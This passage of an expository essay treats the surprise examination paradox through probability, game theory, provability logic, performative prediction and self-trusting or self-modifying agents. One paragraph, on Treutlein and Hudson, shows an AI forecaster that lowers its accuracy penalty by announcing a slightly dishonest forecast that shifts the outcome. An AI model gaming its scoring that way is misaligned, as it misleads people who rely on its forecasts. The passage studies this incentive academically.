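| | Draws the day by lot | Tosses a coin each morning | Maximises average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.200 (0.200) | 0.500 (0.500) | 0.162 (0.162) |
| Tuesday | 0.200 (0.250) | 0.250 (0.500) | 0.165 (0.197) |
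| Wednesday | 0.200 (0.333) | 0.125 (0.500) | 0.171 (0.255) |
| Thursday | 0.200 (0.500) | 0.0625 (0.500) | 0.184 (0.368) |
| Friday | 0.200 (1) | 0.0625 (1) | 0.317 (1) |
| Average surprise | 1.38 bits | 0.94 bits | 1.42 bits |

Narveson's teacher gives the quiz on Friday almost a third of the time, although a Friday quiz surprises nobody. The more likely Friday is, the less the students expect a quiz on the other mornings, and this more than makes up for the weeks without a surprise. The teacher with the coin rarely gives the quiz on Friday, because she wants as few failures as possible and does not care how large the surprise is once it passes the threshold. So how a teacher should maximise surprise depends on how we measure it.

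David Borwein, Jonathan Borwein and Pierre Maréchal solved Narveson's problem for a week of any length in "Surprise Maximization" (2000). Borwein (2005) explains in *Maximizing Surprise* that there is only one best set of probabilities, which always increase towards the end of the week. The chance on a given morning depends only on how many days are left. If the best chance on one morning is q, the best chance on the morning before is q·e^(−q). As the number of days grows, the ratio of the last day's probability to the first day's approaches about 2.13. If the event can happen at any moment instead of on separate days, it is best to make all moments equally likely.

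Their proof uses advanced optimisation methods. *Surprise Maximization* (Eshragh 2020) obtains the same probabilities by dividing a fixed sum of money among the days, much as in the calculation above. Like the student, Eshragh works backwards from the last day, but he never has to rule a day out. His function has the wrong sign for a maximum, so the solution minimises it, but the probabilities are correct.

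None of this was meant to show where the student goes wrong. Borwein says the talk does not discuss the logical resolution of the paradox, and calls the approach an "avoidance" of it.

### A game between the teacher and the students

The calculations above assume that the students know the teacher's method, but they do not explain why she would use it. Elliott Sober's *To give a surprise exam, use game theory* (1998) models the situation on matching pennies. In this game, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. A player who always showed heads would soon lose, so each has to be unpredictable. Sober argues that the teacher should likewise never give the last day a probability of zero.

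In *The surprise exam paradox, rationality, and pragmatics*, Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla (2008) simplify this approach. In their two-day games, the teacher decides each day whether to give the exam, and the students decide whether to predict it. The teacher's favorite outcome is an exam the students have not predicted, and her least favorite is one they have. The students' preferences are the reverse.

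Suppose the exam must take place on day 1 or day 2 and the students can make only one prediction. If the teacher were sure to give the exam on day 1, they would predict it then, and she would do better to wait. If she were sure to wait, they would save their prediction for day 2, and she would do better to give it on day 1. So in a Nash equilibrium both the teacher and the students must choose at random. She sometimes surprises them, but she cannot guarantee it. Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla conclude that the students cannot exclude the last day, since the teacher always has some chance of leaving the exam until then.

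They claim the same result for three other games. One of these is closer to the original story, because the exam must take place and the students can make a new prediction each day. But the claim does not follow from the payoffs in this game. Both sides care only about the final outcome, so a wrong prediction on day 1 does not make the students worse off. They can predict an exam on both days, and the teacher will never surprise them. In the two games where the teacher may decide not to give an exam, a surprise is possible only if the students dislike predicting an exam that does not happen, which the stated preferences do not require.

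DeFigueiredo describes the same trick for Sorensen's line of students. Each student raises his hand if he sees no mark on anybody in front of him. The designated student is then always right, and everybody ahead of him is wrong. DeFigueiredo takes this to show that the teacher can never win, but a student who would have raised his hand with or without the mark does not know that he has it.

One way to repair the game is to count each day as a separate round of matching pennies, so that a false alarm is a point for the teacher. If the exam must be on one of two days, she should give it on day 1 half the time. The students should predict it on day 1 three times out of four, so she surprises them one time in eight.

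Even in the repaired game, predicting the exam is an action, and it can be worth taking when the students are only fairly sure, as Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla recognise. If the teacher were slightly more likely than in equilibrium to give the exam on day 1, the students would always predict it for that day, although they still would not know that it was coming. The game therefore explains why a teacher who wants to surprise her class should be unpredictable, but not what the class can know.

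### Whether the announcement has to be certain

DeFigueiredo, like Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla, concludes that the teacher's announcement is false because no method lets her give a surprise exam with probability 1. For DeFigueiredo, a true statement "must *always* be true". But we don't judge other statements about the future this way. If someone says that it will rain tomorrow and it does, the statement was true, even if the chance of rain was only 60 per cent. Likewise, the teacher's announcement was true because she gave a surprise exam on Wednesday.

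She may also have been certain of it herself. Suppose she tosses her coins on Sunday instead of each morning, sees that the exam will be on Wednesday, and then makes the announcement. If the student does not know that she has looked, on Wednesday morning he still gives an exam that day a chance of 1/2, and her announcement is true.

The puzzle returns if he knows that she would have said nothing had the coins chosen Friday. Her announcement then rules out Friday, and the chances on the four remaining mornings rise from 1/2 to 8/15, 4/7, 2/3 and 1. All four are above the threshold, so an exam on Wednesday is no longer a surprise, though it would have been if she had kept quiet.

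Kim and Vasudevan's solution works for a student who thinks his teacher may be wrong. Such doubt is reasonable with most teachers, and it explains how he can believe the announcement on Sunday and still be surprised by the exam on Wednesday. The solution does not work for a student who is certain that the teacher has allowed for the effect of her announcement, because their proof shows that nobody can be certain of a surprise exam.

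## Reasoners that predict their own conclusions

Fitch's refutation of the announcement allows proofs of any length. A real student has only an evening to think, so his teacher could make the weaker promise that this particular student will not work out the date in time.

### A student with limited time

Suppose the student is a computer program, P. Each evening until the exam, P searches every proof in Peano arithmetic of at most N symbols for one showing that the exam must be the next day if the teacher's announcement is true. The proof may use the fact that there has been no exam so far. The teacher announces S: there will be exactly one exam, on day 1 or day 2, and P will not find such a proof on any evening. She quotes P in full, including N. S therefore refers both to itself and to a program that searches for proofs about S, but Gödel's method can express both references in arithmetic.

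P always does the same thing with the same input, so S is an ordinary prediction of what a machine will do. Whether S comes true depends on N. The proof lengths in this example are only illustrative.

1. If S is true and there is no exam on day 1, the exam is on day 2. This follows immediately from S. Suppose that the shortest proof of it has 1,000 symbols, most of which go on writing out S.
2. If N is at least 1,000 and day 1 passes without an exam, P will find that proof on the second evening, which S rules out. So if S is true, the exam is on day 1. To prove this, we have to write out the first proof and show that P's search will reach it. Suppose that the shortest way of doing so takes 20,000 symbols.
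3. If N is at least 20,000, P will find the second proof on the first evening. S rules this out too, so S is false.

| N | Exam on day 1 | Exam on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | S is true | S is true |
| 1,000 to 19,999 | S is true | S is false |
| 20,000 or more | S is false | S is false |

In the middle row, P can rule out the last day, but a proof that uses that result would be too long. The teacher keeps her word if she chooses day 1. A large N always leads to the bottom row because, although the proofs have to mention N, even a huge number takes few symbols to write.

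The same happens in a longer week. If N is large enough, P refutes S on the first evening, and so can also deduce from S, for each day, that the exam is on that day.

The teacher could promise only that P will find no such proof on the evening before the actual exam. One can argue in her defence that she can probably keep this promise by drawing the day at random, since P has no reason to trust her reasoning and could be sure of the day only if she drew the last one. The reply is that P will still find a proof for every day on every evening, including a proof for the actual exam day on the evening before it.

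The reply is correct about S, since drawing lots affects when the exam takes place but not which proofs exist. However, if P names a day only when its proofs single one out, as Kritchman and Raz require, it will not name any day, so the teacher can still keep a promise about what P will predict.

Limited time does little to explain the ordinary student's surprise. An alphabet of ten symbols gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 symbols, so no computer could finish P's search even in the middle row. But people find the elimination argument in a minute because they do not search blindly. The student in the original story has already reached the bottom row.

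Kripke's other refutation of such announcements, which uses Löb's theorem, does not obviously need unlimited resources either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

### The predictor and the avoider

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers a person who, unlike the program P, reacts to what someone else works out about him. A predictor tries to infer from his information which of two or more options this person, the avoider, will choose. The avoider cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option he gets. He knows what information the predictor has and can work out whatever follows from it before choosing.

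1. Suppose that the predictor's information is true and implies that the avoider will go left.
2. The avoider works this out too, so he knows that the predictor expects him to go left.
3. He goes right.
4. The information therefore implied something false, which contradicts line 1.

Keeping the prediction secret does not protect it here, as it usually would, because true information never implies which option the avoider will choose. Reversing the prediction does not help either, because the avoider copies all of the predictor's reasoning, including any reversals, and acts against the final prediction.

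Scriven also offered to demonstrate that he could defy predictions. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven does the opposite. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so the chance that none of ten guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. This makes it very likely that he could defy even the best prediction once he had heard it. But the theorem also requires the avoider to work out the prediction himself, without being told it.

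Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, attack this requirement. The predictor has to take account of the avoider's calculations, so it needs more time when the avoider calculates more, and the avoider needs more time when the predictor calculates more. Scriven's argument assumes that both can have enough time to finish, given how much the other has. Lewis and Richardson call this the compatibility premise and see no reason to accept it.

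Suppose the predictor and the avoider each have to follow the other's calculation to its end and then take one more step. If the avoider takes 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001, but then the avoider needs 1,002. Each would have to take more steps than the other, so they cannot both finish. If only the predictor finishes, his prediction is correct, but if he does not finish, he has to guess.

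The premise is easy to overlook because it resembles two true statements. For any avoider, there could be a predictor with enough time to predict him, and for any predictor, there could be an avoider with enough time to escape him. It does not follow that a single avoider could escape every predictor.

Scriven could suppose instead that the avoider has no time limit and postpones his choice until he has finished calculating. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then be unlimited too. If either the predictor or the avoider ever finished, the other could eventually finish as well, and the compatibility premise would be true. If the premise is false, both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept as possible even in principle.

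Their objection does not refute the weaker claim that no predictor can predict everyone. But Scriven wanted to show that some choices are unpredictable for every predictor, which requires the premise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the dispute to the examination by making the teacher the avoider and the student the predictor. A teacher with more computing time than the predictor P can run P for each evening, see which days it fails to predict, and choose one of them. But if both sides had ideal powers, the puzzle would only be a riddle about two people who cannot both exist. The original puzzle also does not require the teacher to react to the student, since the teacher may have fixed the date before making the announcement.

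### Claims that belief makes false

A person can make his own predictions false. The medieval philosopher John Buridan gave the example "You do not believe this sentence", which is true exactly when you do not believe it.

If you believe the sentence, it is false. If you believe that it is false, and your beliefs are consistent, then you do not believe the sentence, so it is true and you are wrong again. If you have no opinion, the sentence is true but you have made no mistake, so having no opinion is the best you can do.

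However, this position is uncomfortable for a careful reasoner. Once you notice that you have no opinion, you can deduce that the sentence is true, but accepting that conclusion makes it false. To remain without an opinion, you have to leave the deduction unfinished or not notice what you believe. Someone else can observe that you have no opinion and safely conclude that the sentence is true.

Degrees of belief do not help if a claim depends on a sharp threshold. Suppose that a claim is true exactly when your confidence in it is below one half, and that you always know how confident you are. If your confidence is 30 per cent, you can tell that the claim is true, so you should be certain of it. But once you are certain, you can tell that it is false. No level of confidence is stable. If the chance that the claim is true were instead one minus your confidence, you could settle at exactly one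 half.

An anti-expert on a subject is someone whose opinions about it are reliably wrong. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish learning that your opinions are a poor guide to the truth (you are unreliable) from learning that they tend to be wrong (you are anti-reliable). They prove that there are limits to how mistaken you can reasonably think you are.

A simple case shows why there are such limits. If you are 70 per cent confident that it will rain, and you know that you are, you can be at most 30 per cent confident that your opinion is mistaken, because it is mistaken only if it stays dry. Whatever you think about the weather, you can never be more than 50 per cent confident that you are mistaken. So if you learn that your first impressions of the weather are usually wrong, you cannot keep one while believing that it is probably wrong. The remedy is to believe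 the opposite, and then you will usually be right. This fails only if the opposite opinion would also be wrong, as with Buridan's sentence.

In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) reports that Egan and Elga think it is never rational to believe oneself an anti-expert. Bommarito disagrees for people like us, and describes cases in which this belief makes a real person more rational. The calculation about rain allows such cases because it assumes that you know how confident you are, and people often do not.

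The same instability can affect choices. In an example from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a psychologist predicts with 90 per cent accuracy which of two boxes you will choose. He puts one dollar in the box he expects you to take and ten in the other. If you are about to take the red box, it contains $1.90 on average and the blue one $9.10, so you should switch. But once you are about to take the blue box, the figures are reversed. If you decide by tossing a coin that he cannot predict, the ten dollars are equally likely to be in either box. Each box then contains $5.50 on average, and you have no reason to switch.

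### Forecasts that come true after the agent hears them

Suppose an agent must either act or not act, and always does the opposite of what you tell him he will do. Any forecast you give him about whether he will act will then be wrong.

Now suppose that you tell him the probability p that he will act, and that his chance of acting is then 0.9 − 0.6p. He still reacts against the forecast. His chance of acting is 0.9 if you say he is certain not to act, and 0.3 if you say he is certain to. But the forecast p = 0.5625 is a fixed point, because it solves p = 0.9 − 0.6p. If you tell him the chance is 56.25 per cent, the forecast is correct even after he takes it into account.

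Economists once feared that a forecaster could never correct for such reactions. If you forecast 0.9, the actual chance is 0.36. If you then announce 0.36, it becomes 0.684, then 0.4896, then about 0.606, and each new forecast is wrong again. These forecasts approach 0.5625, but not every such sequence converges. If the chance of acting is 1 − p, where p is the forecast, a forecaster who starts at 0.9 alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, although 0.5 would have been correct. A forecaster who knows how the agent will react can avoid such sequences by solving for the correct forecast before announcing one. Grunberg and Modigliani protested in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that the philosopher Roger Buck, who began from this regress, had misunderstood their theorem about it.

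Let R(p) be the outcome when the public forecast is p. A forecast is correct if R(p) = p, and a correct forecast exists if R is continuous and stays within fixed bounds. This theorem comes from Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), which is about market prices. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election polls in the same year.

The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) uses a graph to explain this for a single number between 0 and 1. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome up the side, so the correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The graph of R starts on the left edge, so it cannot start below the diagonal, and it ends on the right edge, so it cannot end above it. If you can draw the graph without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal at least once. For several quantities, the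 result follows from a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

Scriven objected that voters' reactions to a forecast may not be continuous. Suppose that a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote without a forecast, but that 5 per cent of the electorate would desert her if a forecast showed her winning. She gets 47 per cent if the forecast is above 50 and 52 per cent otherwise, so no forecast is correct. If only 1 per cent deserted her, a forecast of 51 would be correct. Scriven thought such jumps quite likely at 50 per cent, because the predicted winner changes there.

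Votes also come in whole numbers, so no electorate reacts strictly continuously. This is a minor problem if raising the forecast by one vote changes the result by only a few votes, because some forecast will then be nearly right. Markets can present a deeper problem. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecasters rely on a very narrow class of data.

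Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that even if a correct forecast exists, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecasters must know all of R, including how much people will believe them, to find it. If people believe the forecast less, a different forecast is correct.

Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect traffic on it are hermits, and depositors who join a run on a bank are trackers. If all the depositors are trackers and fully believe a public forecast, the forecast can be correct even if nobody could have predicted in private what they would do, because forecasting a run causes one and forecasting no run prevents one.

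Programs can also make predictions about each other come true. Critch's theorem allows programs that can prove things about themselves and one another to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) treats such results as a model of self-fulfilling prophecies, even in one-round games, and calls for similar work on self-defeating prophecies.

If several forecasts would be correct, a forecaster cannot choose between them by correctness alone. Suppose that forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 per cent for a bank run would all be correct. The 50 per cent forecast would be much less informative to depositors than the other two. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster's probabilities can match how often events happen while his average error is as large as possible, once we account for the forecasts' effect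 on events.

A forecaster may also have a reason to avoid the correct forecast. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider an AI system whose predictions are scored for accuracy but also influence what happens. Such scores normally reward honest probabilities, but they can fail to do so in this case.

Our agent whose chance of acting is 0.9 − 0.6p illustrates this. Suppose that the forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the agent acts and 0 if he does not. The average penalty is then 0.9 − 2.4p + 2.2p², which is smallest when p is about 0.545. The average penalty is 0.2455 for that forecast and 0.2461 for the honest forecast of 0.5625. But if the forecaster announces 0.545, the agent's actual chance of acting is about 0.573. The forecaster gains slightly because this chance is further from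 even, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

A correct probability is also less than Scriven's predictor wanted, because a forecast of 56.25 per cent doesn't settle whether the agent will act on this occasion. Scriven thought that an avoider could defeat forecasts of probability too. If the predictor says that the avoider will pick from the first half of his options r per cent of the time, the avoider can do so 100 − r per cent of the time. That rule fails when r is 50, because the two percentages are then equal. To escape every forecast, the avoider's behaviour has to change abruptly at some value of r. For example, he could never pick from the first half if r is at least 50 and always do so otherwise.

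### Simulating oneself

The avoider and Buridan's sentence may seem to show that no agent can accurately simulate itself learning the simulation's output, because learning the output would change the agent, which would change the correct output, and so on without end.

This conclusion is false. If a program answers 7 whatever forecast of its answer it reads, a forecast of 7 is correct, and reading it does not change the answer. A program that repeats whatever forecast it reads makes every forecast correct. The agent with a chance of 0.9 − 0.6p is affected by hearing the forecast, but he can still find the correct one, 0.5625, by solving p = 0.9 − 0.6p. Self-prediction is impossible in principle only if the agent's reaction leaves no fixed point, meaning no forecast that is still correct after the agent hears it.

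You can coherently believe something whose truth depends on your own state of mind. For example, "You believe this sentence" is true if you believe it and false if you do not, so you can believe it without making a mistake.

A program that predicted its own answer by running a complete copy of itself would never finish, because the copy would have to run its own copy, and so on. But a program does not have to repeat every step to predict its answer. In the two-day example, P's second proof establishes what P would find on the second evening, and P can find that proof on the first evening without carrying out the second evening's search.

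No single method of self-prediction works for every agent. Given any such method, we can write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. For that program, the method either gives a wrong answer or never gives one.

The regress would not protect a condemned prisoner either. While his beliefs keep reversing, he reaches no conclusion for the judge to contradict, but he also does not know which day he will hang. The judge can therefore hang him on any day and keep his word.

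The student can do better than this, because he can make a forecast of his own surprise and keep it. In the earlier five-day example, he was 87 per cent confident on Monday that the exam would surprise him, and learning of this confidence gives him no reason to change it.

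## Reasoners that trust their later selves

A student can forecast his own surprise without changing any of his beliefs. In the elimination argument, however, he works out on Sunday what he will conclude on Thursday evening and adopts that conclusion at once. This is often sensible. If you are sure that tomorrow's newspaper will convince you that the trains are on strike, you can start looking for a bus tonight.

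In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this a requirement of rationality, which he called Reflection. Suppose that a person thinks his later confidence in H might be r. Then his present confidence should satisfy

P(H | my later confidence in H is r) = r.

For example, supposing that tomorrow he will be 70 per cent confident of rain, a reasoner who trusts his later self should be 70 per cent confident of it now. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes this as treating one's future self as an expert, and states the principle roughly as the rule that present confidence should equal the expected value of future confidence.

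The rule about averages follows from the formula but is weaker. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner who is 50 per cent confident of a claim. He expects to learn whether it is true and then become certain of the opposite. His expected later confidence is 50 per cent, which matches his present confidence, yet he does not trust his later self.

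Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a betting argument. Suppose a woman is 50 per cent confident of H today and knows that she will be 90 per cent confident tomorrow. Today a bookmaker gives her 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true, and tomorrow he sells it back to her for 90 cents. She considers each trade fair when she makes it, but she loses 40 cents whether or not H is true. Maher (1992) considers this argument fallacious. The loss shows that her two opinions conflict, but today's opinion may not be the mistaken one.

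### Forgetting and impairment

You are certain today that you had soup for lunch. A year from now you will have forgotten, and since you have soup about one day in ten, you will be about 10 per cent confident that you had it today. Reflection would require you to be about 10 per cent confident now, even though you have just eaten the soup.

Impairment raises the same problem. A woman on her way to a party may know that by midnight she will be sure she can drive home safely, but that gives her no reason to be sure of it now. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would ruin his judgement. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* adds cases in which someone knows that misleading evidence will produce his later opinion, and reports that most philosophers find the principle implausible.

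It can be hard to tell whether a case involves forgetting. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of waking and wake her again on Tuesday. Adam Elga argued that when she wakes on Monday she should give heads a probability of 1/3, although on Sunday she gave it 1/2 and knew she would change her mind. He took this as a counterexample to Reflection. Monton (2002) replies that van Fraassen can defend the principle by building on what he had already said about forgetting.

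Two proposals keep part of the principle. Maher denies that rationality requires Reflection, but holds that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change of opinion that violates it. The woman is right to discount her midnight opinion in advance, and would do well to avoid forming it. Spohn, in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, keeps van Fraassen's principle for learning and other changes for the better, and adds a similar backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse. In the soup case, the later self would defer to the earlier one.

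On Thursday evening, the student has not forgotten anything or been drugged. Suppose that on Sunday he gives a probability of 19 per cent to an exam on each of the five days and 5 per cent to there being no exam, so he is 95 per cent sure of an exam. If four days pass without one, he will be only 79 per cent sure. But there is a 76 per cent chance that he will have had the exam by then and be certain of it, so his expected confidence on Thursday evening is still 95 per cent. On Sunday he already agrees that he should be 79 per cent sure if four days pass without an exam, so he satisfies Reflection and is not a counterexample to it.

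Certainty is different, because an average of several possible later confidences can be 100 per cent only if each of them is 100 per cent. A student who on Sunday is certain of the announcement must therefore, by Reflection, be certain that he will still be certain of it on any eve he might reach. This is Binkley's principle about ideal reasoners, and it follows from Reflection only in the case of certainty. A student who is certain on Sunday but foresees doubting on Thursday violates Reflection, and like Ulysses preparing for the Sirens, he has to treat his later state of mind as impaired.

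### Löb's theorem

A reasoner that works only with proofs has no degrees of belief to average. Its natural way to trust its later conclusions is to accept "if I prove P, then P is true". Löb's theorem, which Kripke used to refute Fitch's weaker announcement, shows that the reasoner can accept this only for statements it can already prove.

Let T be a consistent or inconsistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic, and let □P mean that T proves P. Löb's theorem is:

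If T proves "if □P, then P", then T proves P.

The proof uses three facts about □:

- (a) If T proves X, then T proves □X.
- (b) T proves that if □(if X, then Y) and □X, then □Y.
- (c) T proves that if □X, then □□X.

Fact (b) is closure and fact (c) is the KK principle, with proof in place of knowledge.

1. Gödel's method gives us a sentence L that T proves to be equivalent to "if □L, then P".
2. By (a) and (b), T proves that if □L, then □(if □L, then P).
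3. By (c), T also proves that if □L, then □□L. From this and line 2, by (b), T proves that if □L, then □P.
4. Now suppose that T proves "if □P, then P". By line 3, T also proves "if □L, then P".
5. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By (a), T proves □L.
6. From lines 4 and 5, T proves P.

A system can therefore vouch for its own proof of a sentence only if it proves that sentence anyway. If T accepts "if I prove P, then P" for every sentence P, then it proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. (The case where P is 0 = 1 is Gödel's second theorem.)

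The student wants to trust a later self, whose premises may differ from his present ones. Even if they do differ, this trust leads to inconsistency if he also retains what he has proved. Suppose he proves on Sunday that whatever he will prove on Tuesday is true. On Tuesday he still has that proof, but it is now about his current system, so he accepts "if I prove P, then P" for every P. By Löb's theorem, his Tuesday system is inconsistent. To stay consistent, such a reasoner must stop either retaining everything it has proved or trusting everything its later selves will prove.

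But the elimination argument requires the student to trust his later self about only one sentence, the announcement. Line 11 of the two-day derivation uses the conditional "if I know the announcement on the second eve, then it is true". If the student has taken the announcement as a premise, he already accepts it, and the conditional follows trivially. Löb's theorem therefore does not stop a proof-based student from eliminating the days. His problem is that his premises are contradictory, as Fitch showed.

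### Agents that build their successors

General trust matters more for a machine that can rewrite itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action serves its goal, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot work out all the successor's actions in advance, particularly if the successor is cleverer. It has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only on a proof that its action serves the goal, and that what the successor proves is true, so its actions will serve the goal. If the successor uses the same axioms, Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving the second premise, so the agent cannot approve even an exact copy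 of itself.

One partial remedy is to let the successors use weaker systems. Start with T₀, let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁. But each generation can prove less than the one before. The agent with T₃ can be followed by only three generations, and the last, which uses T₀, cannot approve a successor that also uses T₀.

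An endless chain in which every agent trusts the next would avoid this limit, but it leads to the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, each agent's goal is for someone to press a certain button at some time. Each day's agent can press the button or leave the task to the next day's agent, and it will leave the task if it can prove that doing so serves the goal.

1. Tomorrow's agent will act only if it has proved that its action leads to someone pressing the button.
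2. It can always find such an action, because it can press the button itself.
3. Whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true.
4. So if I leave the button today, someone will press it.

Every agent in the chain reasons this way, so nobody ever presses the button, and each agent has proved something false. A deadline would remove the problem, because the last agent would have to press the button and the earlier agents would be right to rely on it. In the surprise examination, by contrast, the argument that leads to the paradox starts from the last day.

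Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved a general result of this kind. If each theory in an infinite sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound, then none of them is true of the ordinary whole numbers. Such theories may be consistent, but an agent that relies on them can be sure that the button will be pressed some day even though it never will be.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains a remedy called parametric polymorphism, which permits an endless chain by weakening the trust. The agent's theory has a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. If the theory proves a claim about κ, the agent may conclude only that the claim holds for κ − 1, and only if κ is not 0. This rule is safe for every value of κ because it permits nothing when κ is 0, relies only on what the theory proves when κ is 0 if κ is 1, and so on.

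Suppose the goal is for nothing to go wrong in the next κ steps. The successor will act one step later, on a proof that nothing will go wrong in the κ steps after that. The agent may rely on κ − 1 of those steps, which together with the present step make κ. All generations can therefore use the same theory. But the agent cannot rely on a successor to bring something about eventually. If the goal is that someone presses the button within κ steps, the agent must allow for κ = 0, so it must press the button at once, even if waiting would be better.

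Armstrong also observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with results about agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, an earlier self trusts a later one if it does not prefer to modify the later self when given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

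If such an agent chooses all its future responses at once, the result is easy to prove, but there is no later reasoning for it to trust. An agent that decides each response when the occasion arises is more interesting, but its predictions about itself can trap it. Suppose you ask it twice to press a red or a green button, and it forgets its first answer before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably chooses red on the other occasion, red is the better choice now, so it chooses red and its prediction comes true. An agent that could rewrite itself would want to escape this trap.

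Demski and colleagues therefore assume that there are no such traps, that each modification changes only one response, and that a modification brings no reward apart from the behaviour it produces. The agent knows which rule it will follow later but need not know what the rule will recommend. They prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The most demanding further assumption is that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as the best option will turn out to be worth. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present the results as preliminary sketches and acknowledge the need for a better account of how an agent with limited computing power reasons about itself.

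### A machine that knows its own code

All these agents are assumed to know exactly how they work. A reasoner could instead keep its trust in itself without knowing its own program. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2013) shows that an ideal knowing machine can trust itself or know its own program, but not both.

Suppose a machine knows exactly the sentences that program number m lists, and it knows this. It can then write a sentence N that is true exactly when program m does not list N, and so when the machine does not know N. If the machine also knows that everything it knows is true, it can prove that it does not know N. But this also proves N, so the machine does know N. This contradiction is closely related to the paradox of the knower.

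Other writers had found versions of this contradiction, which *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) sums up as "a machine cannot know its own code". Alexander noticed that the arguments all assume, in one form or another, that the machine knows its own factivity. His theorem is about a language that adds the operator K to arithmetic. Let Wₑ be the set of numbers that program e lists. There is a machine with the following properties:

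1. It satisfies the axioms of "epistemic arithmetic mod factivity". Its knowledge is closed under logic, obeys the KK principle and is factive. It knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, including induction for formulas that contain K. It also knows the principles just mentioned, except that the axioms do not require it to know factivity.
2. For every formula φ with no free variable except x, there is a program e such that the machine knows: for all x, Kφ if and only if x is in Wₑ.
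3. There is a fixed number m such that, for every sentence P, the machine knows: KP if and only if the code number of P is in Wₘ.

The third clause states the sense in which the machine knows its own code. To build the machine, Alexander considers, for each number n, a list of axioms that includes the claim "I know exactly what program n lists". A computer can list the consequences of those axioms. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a number n for which program n itself lists exactly these consequences, so the claim is true. The other axioms are true too, so everything the machine knows is true. We can prove this from outside, but the machine cannot know it, by the argument about N.

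The opposite choice is possible too. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) constructs a machine that knows its own factivity, and the logician Timothy Carlson proved that such a machine can also know that it has some code, without knowing which. Most people are probably closer to Carlson's machine, since they take for granted that whatever they know is true and have no idea what program, if any, would produce their knowledge.

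Alexander extended the result to several machines. Each can know the code of all the others and also know that those below it in a certain order are factive, provided that the order does not descend forever. If we treat the student's selves on Sunday, Tuesday and Thursday as three machines, with the later ones lower, Sunday's self can know that the two later ones are factive. But Tuesday's self cannot keep all of this knowledge, because it knows its own code and so cannot also know that it is itself factive. The students modelled by Aldini and colleagues, described earlier, are an example of the opposite order, in which each self trusts only earlier ones. If their teacher adds to her announcement that whatever they conclude from it will be true, the contradiction returns.

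### Prices for sentences

Logical induction is a theory of what to believe about mathematical facts before one can prove them. For example, a reasoner with no quick way to work out a distant digit of π should assign a probability of about 10 per cent that it is a 7. A reasoner that follows the theory gives up certainty but can still know its own code and keep a good deal of trust in itself. *Logical Induction* (2016) sets out the theory in full, and Garrabrant and colleagues later published a short version.

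The theory treats probabilities as prices. Each day, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence. Traders, which are programs that run reasonably fast, can buy or sell shares at that price, and a share pays $1 if the sentence is true. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

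Suppose the reasoner kept a price of 60 cents on each of a series of true sentences that a fast program can write down. A trader could buy them all, wait for the proofs and grow rich. The prices in the series must therefore approach $1, even if finding the proofs takes far longer than setting the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's conjectures after checking enough of them.

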